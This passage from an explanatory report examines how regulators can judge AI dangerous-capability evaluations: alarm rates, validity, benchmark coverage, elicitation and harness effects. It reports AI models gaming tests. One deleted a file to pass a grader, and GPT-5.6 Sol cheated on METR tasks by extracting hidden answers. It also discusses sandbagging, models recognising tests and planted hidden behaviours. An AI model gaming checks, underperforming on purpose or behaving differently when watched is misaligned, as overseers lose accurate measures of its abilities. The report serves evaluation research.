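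A realistic evaluation reflects real-world conditions, such as noisy inputs, incomplete information and the part that people play in an attack. A carefully scored test that uses a range of recent flaws in real hospital software is specific, sensitive and rigorous, but it is unrealistic if it runs in a sealed environment without internet access. A real attacker could look up documentation or download tools, so some dangerous models will fail the test's tasks but succeed in practice. If running offline lowered the demanding test's alarm rates from 90 to 60 per cent for dangerous models and from 40 to 30 per cent for safe ones, a clean result would leave the estimate at 6 per cent, and the regulator could no longer allow release. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a paper by practitioners at the testing company Pattern Labs, points out that some published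 evaluations ran offline for safety reasons.

Sensitivity is the ability to detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, and it affects the gap between the two alarm rates. Even with internet access, the hospital test would be uninformative if it used only flaws that every current model can exploit, because it would be saturated, or only flaws that no model can exploit, because it wouldn't flag any model. Partial credit can restore some of the gap. Gekker and colleagues recommend scoring intermediate checkpoints, so that a model that finds the flaw but can't write a working exploit gets a different score from one that finds nothing.

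To be specific, meaning that it rarely flags safe models, an evaluation must be tied closely enough to the risk the regulator is assessing. A test of whether a model can fix ordinary bugs in a company's real software, such as a wrongly sorted list, would flag good programming assistants whether or not they can break into anything. It would therefore raise the false alarm rate, even if it were realistic, sensitive and rigorous. Some cyber evaluations have had this problem. Gekker and colleagues found that several draw on CSAW, a hacking competition in which some tasks test general computer science, such as finding a path through a maze.

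A rigorous evaluation follows measurement science, which includes validity and reliability. Without rigour, the regulator can't trust the alarm rates. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that had to match a file's contents and got a nearly perfect score by deleting the file and submitting nothing. An otherwise good study can also lack rigour because it is too small. In the invented uplift study of laboratory novices, 30 of 100 succeeded with the model and 20 of 100 without it. This difference is not statistically significant by the usual 5 per cent standard, so the developer could report "no significant uplift".

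A study of that size would detect a true ten-point uplift only a little over a third of the time, which makes it a lax test. A non-significant result would lower the invented regulator's estimate from 10 per cent to just under 7. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and recommends at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. Detecting a ten-point uplift that reliably would take roughly 480 people in each group. The paper also recommends that a developer claiming safety run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data show that any uplift lies within limits set in advance.

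### When nobody knows the rates

No regulator knows what share of new models is dangerous, but researchers have tried to fill this kind of gap by asking experts. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) showed cybersecurity experts tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. For each task, they asked how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware successfully if that was the hardest task its model could solve. The starting figure without a model was 25 per cent. The experts' estimates rose to 30–35 per cent for the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and to 40–65 per cent for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question, the organisers excluded two participants who had misread the question, and the rest disagreed widely.

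The estimate also covers only one step in an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to a whole scenario, from the number of attackers to the damage in dollars. It argues that such a risk model can show where further evaluation would help most, but acknowledges that there is little data on real harm to check the model against. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which link many uncertain quantities and update them together, so that a test result is one piece of evidence among several. For a new AI model that has no estimate, Mougan and colleagues suggest choosing tests based on early indicators such as its training data and how widely the developer will distribute it.

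These methods don't produce a reliable starting estimate, but a regulator may not need one. If the starting estimate is 24 per cent or lower, a clean result on the demanding test brings it below 5 per cent. Officials who disagree about whether 5 or 20 per cent of models are dangerous can therefore still agree on the release. After a clean result on the lax test, they could agree only if all their starting estimates were below about 6.7 per cent.

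Alarm rates are harder to do without. Kaur says that a tester can measure the rate for dangerous models by running the test on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Developers often build such models, but almost none report the resulting rate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, show that such a rate can be measured but can also be unstable. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but it helped much less with models that had learned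 from example conversations. A rate measured on one kind of reference model may therefore be badly wrong for a new model that developed its dangerous trait differently.

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these figures don't measure false alarms, which can be a serious problem. In a blinded exercise reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers initially flagged all three safe models and missed one of the two that had been trained to underperform. The exercise included too few models to estimate error rates.

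Assuming the wrong alarm rate can make evaluators very confident in a wrong estimate of risk. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) works through an example that starts from even odds that a model is malicious. If a malicious model would misbehave in 1 per cent of tests, independently each time, about a thousand clean tests reduce the odds to less than 1 in 20,000. The paper then questions this assumption, because a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well in every test, which would make the thousand clean results almost worthless.

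A rough upper limit on the share of safe models the test flags may be enough. In the invented example, if the demanding test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models, a clean result justifies release as long as the test flags fewer than about 79 per cent of safe ones. But a regulator shouldn't accept such a high rate lightly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily, and Gekker and colleagues add that people may have stopped trusting the test by the time a real danger appears.

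### One number for several kinds of danger

Mougan and colleagues also note that informational value has several dimensions. A test may be informative about one aspect of a risk and uninformative about another, so no single figure can settle which of two tests is better. For example, in AuditBench, giving the investigator summaries from an automated testing tool called Petri lowered its overall success rate only slightly, from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent. But with the summaries, the investigator found models that defer too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, while its success with another hidden behaviour, related to animal welfare, fell from 60 runs to 37.

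*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats danger as a scale instead of dividing models into safe and dangerous. In its theoretical model, the chance of detecting that an AI system has crossed a danger threshold is 1 − e^(−A), where A is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. The tests are therefore likely to detect a system far above the threshold but will probably miss one that has only just crossed it. Tests that detect 90 per cent of dangerous models overall could still perform poorly on borderline ones, which may be the models a regulator is most unsure about.

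A regulator can partly address this by calculating the risk separately for each scenario and level of danger, but it then needs even more alarm rates that nobody has measured. Bova and colleagues accept that absolute detection rates are hard to quantify, but think evidence about relative performance is still useful. If one test flags more dangerous models and fewer safe ones than another, it is more informative whatever the starting estimate. When a test flags more of both, as the demanding test does compared with the lax one, the ranking depends on the starting estimate and how harmful each kind of error is.

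Even without knowing how common dangerous models are, a regulator can also give no weight to a test that flags dangerous and safe models equally often. It can require a developer that relies on a clean result to report how often the test flagged a reference model with the dangerous ability, and an upper limit on how often it flags safe models. Developers seem to be far from meeting such a requirement. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate for which the developer gave the exact numbers of harmful results and trials.

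## Whether the score measures the risk

A test's alarm rates are worth measuring only if its score depends on the danger in question. Suppose a developer reports that its model exploited 20 of 50 recent flaws in hospital software. This figure could mislead a regulator in several ways that test designers have named.

| Property | What it means | How "20 of 50" could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate within the test setting | The grading program counts a crashed server as a successful break-in |
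| Construct validity | The test measures the property it is said to measure | All 50 flaws follow one textbook pattern, so the test measures recall of that pattern rather than skill at finding new flaws |
| External validity | The result holds outside the test setting | Real hospitals run the software behind monitoring that the test lacks |
| Reproducibility | Others who repeat the test get a consistent result | A second team with the same code and settings gets 8 of 50 |

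These properties overlap. If the model had seen the flaws during training, the result would be inaccurate and the test would measure memory instead of skill.

Validity also depends on the conclusion someone draws from the score. The 500-question security quiz is a reasonable measure of textbook knowledge, but the 84 per cent score is misleading when the developer presents it as a measure of cyber risk.

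### What the Code requires

Appendix 3.1 of the European Commission's Code of Practice commits signatories to evaluating their models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Code's glossary gives examples of how to demonstrate each one. For internal validity, a developer might use large enough samples, keep the test questions out of the training data and repeat the test under different conditions. For external validity, it might document how the test environment differs from the real world. For reproducibility, it might have an independent party repeat the test, or give the AI Office its data and code.

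The glossary sets no minimum sample size and no limit on how far a test may differ from real conditions. The appendix also applies only to the full risk assessment, which a developer must complete before release and repeat after certain later changes. Developers can run lighter tests at other times without following the appendix.

Construct validity, the property the security quiz most obviously lacks, is in neither the list nor the glossary. The developer could keep the 500 questions secret, run them ten times and have an outside laboratory confirm the score. It could even claim external validity, because the model would probably answer similar questions about equally well in ordinary use. An official would have to object on other grounds, the best of which is probably Measure 3.2. It requires methods that are "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk". The glossary defines "appropriate"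 as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and a test of the wrong property isn't suitable. So the Code arguably requires construct validity, but the official would have to make that argument.

The omission matters most where the Code relies on "light-weight benchmarks". A developer can skip independent external testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on the relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. If those benchmarks mainly test textbook knowledge, the new model could meet this condition even if it were much better than the old one at breaking into networks. The developer would then lose the exemption only if it foresaw a materially different risk scenario or had some other reason to think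 the new model was more dangerous.

### What general benchmarks ask about

Developers often publish scores on general benchmarks, but these scores provide little information about the Code's most serious risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the Code's lists of capabilities and propensities. The six were MMLU, Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA, BBQ (a test of social bias) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard questions written by experts).

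Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers then had three language models label the same sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, so the researchers used it to sort the full set. Its agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement.

On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's Code-relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. A question can belong to several categories, so the shares of all categories add up to more than 100 per cent. Only 31 questions in the whole set concerned offensive cyber capabilities, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

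The categories with no questions are more informative than those with large percentages. Prandi and colleagues counted a question as being about hallucination if a wrong answer would be a false statement, which includes most factual exam questions. They acknowledge that this does not distinguish not knowing something from making it up. Their count of 115,700 questions for MMLU also seems to include its training questions, since the test on which developers report scores has about 14,000. Neither problem affects the finding that none of the questions were about evading oversight.

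The study also adds up the questions relevant to each of the Code's four main risks and reports 88.2 per cent coverage for harmful manipulation. Nearly all of this comes from questions about hallucination and social bias, and only 642 questions concern manipulation, persuasion or deception. The 88.2 per cent shouldn't reassure a regulator, because a model that never hallucinates could still be very good at persuading voters.

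The study's main limit is its choice of benchmarks. The six it uses include none of the specialised tests for dangerous capabilities that developers also run, sometimes with outside groups such as METR. In their survey of company documents, Prandi and colleagues listed biology tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, as used by both OpenAI and Anthropic, but they did not include those tests in their analysis. They acknowledge that specialised and often confidential tests exist, but argue that these are not part of a standard public system of accountability. The study therefore shows that a developer who submits only general benchmark scores has given the regulator almost no evidence about loss of control, but it doesn't show that developers fail to test for it.

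### Tests with the same name

A benchmark can measure something other than what its name suggests. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

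The 53.4 per cent figure may overstate how well the field does, because the reviewers counted papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured what users want. On the other hand, the review covers papers published up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it doesn't show how good those companies' newer tests for dangerous capabilities are. Most papers also had only one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same paper they agreed only moderately.

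Bean and colleagues looked at how researchers justify their benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked at the scores instead. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that gave usable rankings. Their method assumes that two benchmarks should rank the models in a similar order if both measure bias, and that their rankings should be less alike if one measures bias and the other reasoning.

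Safety benchmarks often failed the first check. Many pairs of benchmarks with the same label, whether refusal, bias or unsafe-content detection, produced rankings that were unrelated or even reversed. A model that scores well on one refusal benchmark may therefore score poorly on another. Desai and colleagues caution that the benchmarks are not necessarily badly made, because "refusal" may cover several distinct behaviours. But a law that required a "bias evaluation" without further detail would let the developer choose whichever test suited its model.

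BBQ failed the second check. One of its questions reads "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on the reasoning benchmarks than with scores on the other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.15 higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. BBQ also supplied about 96 per cent of the bias questions in *Bench-2-CoP*. So even where general benchmarks seem to cover a risk thoroughly, the usual score may mainly reflect how well a model reasons. BBQ also has a separate bias score, which companies report less often.

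A test's format can matter more than its subject to how models rank. In one analysis, a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings on two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models much as other multiple-choice tests did, but differently from refusal tests in which models wrote free answers and another model graded them.

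A regulator could apply the same method to the cyberattack law. It could rank 30 existing models separately by their scores on the security quiz, on MMLU and on the test of 50 recent flaws. If the quiz ranking resembled the MMLU ranking much more than the ranking by flaws exploited, the quiz would be measuring general knowledge. This check is easy to run, but Desai and colleagues acknowledge a weakness. Stronger models tend to do better at almost everything, so even a good test of hacking would correlate with MMLU. The study also covers only tests with a single question and answer, not the long tasks that matter most for cyber risk.

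### Faulty questions

A benchmark can have a sensible subject and still contain faulty questions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench that human reviewers had screened for errors. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training, and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. In a second audit that year, it found faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder set.

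The 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI checked the tasks where faults were most likely. Even so, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 per cent, are faulty. Faulty grading makes a model look weaker, while prior exposure to the tasks makes it look stronger, and the final score doesn't show which effect is larger.

A score that is too low can hide the danger in a test for a dangerous ability, whereas it is only a nuisance for a company that sells programming assistants. If the grading program for the 50 hospital flaws rejected working exploits for 16 per cent of them, a model that could exploit 20 would score about 17. If the program wrongly rejected more exploits, or the threshold were just below 20, the error could change the release decision.

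Under the European Commission's Code, a developer's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which gives officials one way to spot such faults. If 16 per cent of the questions are faulty, the chance that the samples include at least one of them is 58 per cent with five samples and over 99 per cent with 30, though the official would still have to recognise the fault. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should for a test that a release decision depends on.

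### From a written test to the laboratory

Biology provides the clearest comparison between written scores and practical results. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, contains questions about solving problems that come up in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent on it, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. These scores alone do not show that a novice with such a model would be as capable as an expert.

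Hong and colleagues tested something close to that conclusion in a randomised laboratory trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks and let only some of them use AI models from mid-2025. Four people (5.2 per cent) in the group with the models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the group without them.

The trial can't establish that the models didn't help. So few people finished that the true completion rate with a model could be anywhere from about a fifth of the rate without one to nearly three times that rate. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 per cent, researchers would need about 530 people in each group, and this trial had about 76.

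Individual tasks give a little more information, because more people succeed at a single task than at the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes the possibility that the models reduced novices' chances, perhaps by giving confident but wrong advice, and the possibility that they more than doubled them. The result therefore gives a regulator little reason to be more or less worried than it was before the trial.

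Small effects on single tasks can also compound. If an attack had three steps and a novice had a 40 per cent chance of completing each one, the chance of completing all three would be 6.4 per cent. A model that made each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed would raise that to 17.6 per cent. These numbers are invented and assume that the steps are independent. The participants with models did not finish more often, but the example shows how that result and the estimated 1.4 can both be compatible with a real uplift.

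The trial weakens the case for using a written test score to predict how much a model would help a novice. Written questions leave out manual skill, such as keeping cells alive or noticing that a sample looks wrong, and a novice may not know which question to ask the model. But the score may be a much better guide to the risk from a trained biologist who has the manual skill and is stuck on a technical problem, since good troubleshooting advice could be exactly what that person needs. So whether a written biology test is valid for a law's purpose depends on whom the risk scenario describes.

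*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research service, points out that a high capability score does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model less capable than the leading ones can still be dangerous in a specific way. The study recommends designing tests for each risk with experts in the field, such as biologists for biological weapons.

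Laboratory trials also have limited external validity. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so they use safer tasks and assume the results carry over. Volunteers may also be less persistent than a determined attacker. Models have improved considerably since mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models seems to have appeared. A developer that cites Hong and colleagues as evidence about a current model is therefore relying on results for much weaker ones. This problem will recur, because a trial can take months to run and analyse, and developers may replace the models before the results appear.

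### Does realism solve the problem?

If written tests are too far from real attacks, evaluators can use more realistic ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has models attack simulated computer networks. The model has to find its way through a network and combine several steps into an attack. This is much closer to what a criminal gang would do to a hospital than answering a question about a flaw or exploiting a single program.

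However, these simulations leave out active defenders, the people who would notice an intrusion and try to stop it. Suppose a model completes a 30-step attack in 60 per cent of its attempts on an undefended network. If defenders had a 5 per cent chance of catching it at each step, it would go undetected through all 30 steps only 21 per cent of the time. Its success rate would fall to about 13 per cent, so the simulation would have overstated its chances against a single hospital almost fivefold.

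But a gang could attack more than one hospital. If it tried 20, with the same 13 per cent chance at each, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 94 per cent chance of getting into at least one. The undefended simulation would then be misleading about each individual attack but roughly right about whether the gang eventually succeeds. These figures are invented, but they show that a test can be unrealistic in one respect and still answer the regulator's question correctly.

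AISI or another tester could add defenders, but would have to choose which kind. A large bank may have staff watching its network all night, while a small hospital may have one technician who works only during the day. A model's success rate against the bank's team wouldn't apply to the hospital. Human defenders also perform differently from day to day, which makes the result harder to reproduce, and automated ones may miss things that people would notice. Simulating an attack removes the doubt about whether a quiz resembles one, but the tester still has to judge whether the simulated network resembles the likely targets.

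Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who was a vice-chair of one of the working groups behind the Code, told NPR that evaluators introduce more sources of variation into the result as they move from testing a model to testing a whole system, and then several systems together. "It's a mess," she said. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that we can learn much from results beyond the specific settings of a test. He still thinks evaluations can be meaningful, and that they provide fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

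A realistic test therefore still leaves a gap between the score and the real risk, but the gap is usually easier to assess. A regulator would struggle to say how a score of 84 per cent on a quiz relates to a hospital's security, because the two have so little in common. Comparing a particular hospital's monitoring with that of a simulated network is much easier, and security experts can give a rough answer. This is why the Code's suggestion that developers document how a test diverges from the real world is useful.

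Such a document would be more useful if the developer also said whether each difference makes the test easier or harder than a real attack. Having no defenders makes it easier, while having no internet access or a tight limit on attempts makes it harder. A model's failure is good evidence of low risk only when the test is easier than the real attack, so the tester should remove the obstacles that make the test harder before anyone relies on that failure.

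## Whether the test brings out what the model can do

A model can fail a realistic test and still have the ability the tester was looking for. It may have run out of computing time, lacked a tool or refused to try. If a model exploits 20 of 50 flaws in hospital software, the tester knows it can exploit at least 20, but not that it can't exploit the other 30. Elicitation is the tester's effort to bring out abilities that a test might otherwise miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's current flagship model, describes its capability results as a lower bound for this reason. Better prompts, further training, longer runs or different software around the model could bring out more.

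A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if nothing has inflated it. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that Chrome uses to run web pages' code. OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because Astra's training data could have included some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

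### What raises a score

An AI agent usually does better if it can use more computing power while it works. Testers measure this power in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI therefore describes capability as a curve that shows how the score changes with the token budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. In tests that AISI reported with the company Irregular in March 2026, larger budgets substantially raised success on cyber tasks, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. A budget that was large enough to test an older model may therefore be too small for a newer one.

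According to The Decoder, AISI found that every model stopped improving within the standard computing budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Extra computing helped most where an agent could check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. A small budget is therefore more likely to hide danger in a cyber test than in a test of medical advice.

Repeated attempts raise a score too, but how much depends on why the model failed. Suppose a model exploits 5 of 50 flaws when it gets one attempt at each. If it has a 10 per cent chance of exploiting each flaw, ten independent attempts would bring the total to about 33. If it has a 50 per cent chance with ten of the flaws and no chance with the rest, ten attempts would bring the total to only about 10. The tester can't distinguish these two cases by giving the model one attempt at each flaw. The tester also shouldn't always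 count the best of ten attempts. A criminal knows when an exploit has worked, but a novice with ten suggested fixes for a failed laboratory procedure may have no way to pick the right one.

AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times the training compute would have. On that estimate, good elicitation could make a model at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10^26.

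Refusals can lower a score enough to change the conclusion. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI treats 80 per cent as a warning level. Astra scored 63.33 per cent, the equivalent of 38 correct answers. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent, or 54 answers. SecureBio leaves out the questions that a model refuses. If the 16 extra answers were the only refusals, its method would give 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent, which is also above the warning level.

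A more direct method is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that such a version of Claude Opus 5 was still well below the ability needed to run an influence campaign by itself, while the fully trained model refused to take part. The helpful-only version isn't always the stronger one. On a protein-prediction test scored out of 1, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only model scored 0.35, so OpenAI reported the higher result.

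### Which attacker the tester should match

Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's Code requires signatories to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art. The techniques must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers, for example by sandbagging. The appendix suggests adjusting the model's computing time, tools and surrounding software, as well as improving prompts and training the model further.

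It also requires the developer, at a minimum, to match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" in its risk scenario and the context in which it expects people to use the model. That context includes products the developer is planning or considering, as well as known uses of similar models, unless the developer can rule out a similar use of its own. A company that now offers a model only as a chatbot but plans to sell it as a programming agent therefore has to test it with the tools the agent will have.

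The choice of attacker can change the result of the cyberattack test completely. The results in this table are invented.

| Attacker in the scenario | What the tester gives the model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with a chat subscription | The public version, no tools, one evening of attempts | 2 of 50 |
| Criminal gang | A command line, standard attack software, €10,000 of computing | 20 of 50 |
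| Foreign intelligence service | A version without refusals, further training, expert guidance, €1 million of computing | 41 of 50 |

Under the Code, the developer writes the risk scenario, so it could make the test easier to pass by choosing the amateur as the attacker. The duty to minimise under-elicitation counts against this, but the Code doesn't say how much effort is enough. An official reviewing the test should therefore check which attacker it assumes before looking at the score. The hospital scenario is about a gang, and a result of 2 out of 50 with no tools is weak evidence of what a gang could do.

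How a developer releases the model also affects which row applies. If anyone can download the model, a skilled person can remove its refusals and share the altered copy. The gang would then have some of the intelligence service's advantages without its expertise. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* grades cyber tasks by difficulty, from technical non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert. These grades could help a tester choose tasks where the model's help would add to a particular attacker's own skills.

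### Does this overstate the risk from ordinary users?

Developers can reasonably object that most customers never retrain a model or spend thousands of euros on a single task. A result that depends on expert guidance may reflect the expert's ability as much as the model's. Even when a model succeeds, its solution may be hard to use. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a version of that OpenAI model without refusals outperformed earlier models on one biosecurity task, but SecureBio judged that the model's solution would be inconvenient for a malicious actor in practice.

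The objection is right that a regulator shouldn't treat the highest score, 41 out of 50, as an estimate of what an amateur could achieve. A law aimed at harm from everyday use, such as bad medical advice, should rely on a test of the public version under normal conditions. The objection is much weaker for catastrophic risks, because these depend on the few most capable attackers rather than on the average customer. Techniques also become easier to use over time, since one expert can build a tool that many amateurs then run.

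Testing with strong elicitation also helps the developer judge what less well-resourced users could do. If the model fails even with the intelligence service's resources, it would probably fail for the gang and the amateur too, so the developer may not need to test those cases separately. If it succeeds, the developer can repeat the test with fewer resources to find out who else could get the same result. But AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports. Even an expensive test may miss something, which is one reason to include a safety margin in the release decision.

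### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task, shows it what is happening and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives a score of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other.

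The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to keep from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long. In July, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the reasoning of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. As a result, the model repeatedly had to work out the game again. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

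Astra got its higher score at a lower cost and with a lower reasoning setting. With the Provider Adapter and reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7 per cent for about $23,500. With the Standard harness and maximum reasoning, it scored 62.7 per cent for about $26,100.

A regulator that wants to compare companies or track progress should use the Standard figure, because every model faces the same conditions. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, mixed the two figures up by comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra's comparable figure was 62.7 per cent.

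A regulator that wants to know what people could do with the model after release should prefer the Provider Adapter figure. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent, so the condition in Appendix 3.2 about expected use also supports using this harness. To match a skilled attacker, a tester might also let the model write its own tools, as ARC Prize did in a separate experiment. The same settings could matter in any long task, including a cyberattack, although the games don't measure a dangerous ability.

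OpenAI looked for the missing settings because the low score puzzled it, and a higher score makes its model more attractive to customers. In a test for a dangerous ability, a low score makes release easier, so the developer has much less reason to check whether a problem with the harness lowered the score. A regulator should therefore check this.

### When the model cheats

In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) gave three very different estimates of the model's "50% time horizon" from one set of tests. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the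 task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
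| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide.

The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful one for a regulator that wants to know how much work the model completes within the rules. It may be too low as a measure of ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. The figure of over 270 hours may be too high, because it counts cheating as days of work when the model may only have found the answer rather than worked it out. If a law aims to detect models that could automate AI research, the regulator should ask the tester to close the loopholes and run the affected tasks again.

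For cyber risk, finding a loophole is a relevant skill, but the time a person would need for the original task doesn't show how hard the loophole was to find. For loss of control, the rate of cheating matters more than any time horizon. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions, which the tester chooses, can influence that rate.

METR still believed, based on other evidence, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. That evidence was the long-term trend and benchmark results from OpenAI.

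### Models that recognise a test

Test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes elicitation harder. Sandbagging is when a model performs below its ability, either as its own strategy or because someone trained it to.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI, measured how often models say in their written reasoning that they are being tested. During one experimental OpenAI training run, the rate rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so safety training can't explain the rise.

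The same study trained OpenAI's o3 model not to deceive people or secretly break rules. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but the share of samples in which it mentioned the test rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. Further experiments showed that reasoning about being tested made o3 less likely to act covertly, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. The samples in which o3 mentioned the test are too few to explain most of the fall, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

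*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six openly available models and found that a simple classifier could use their internal activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The classifier's accuracy score was above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models represent a difference between the two kinds of prompt, but it doesn't show that the difference changes what they do.

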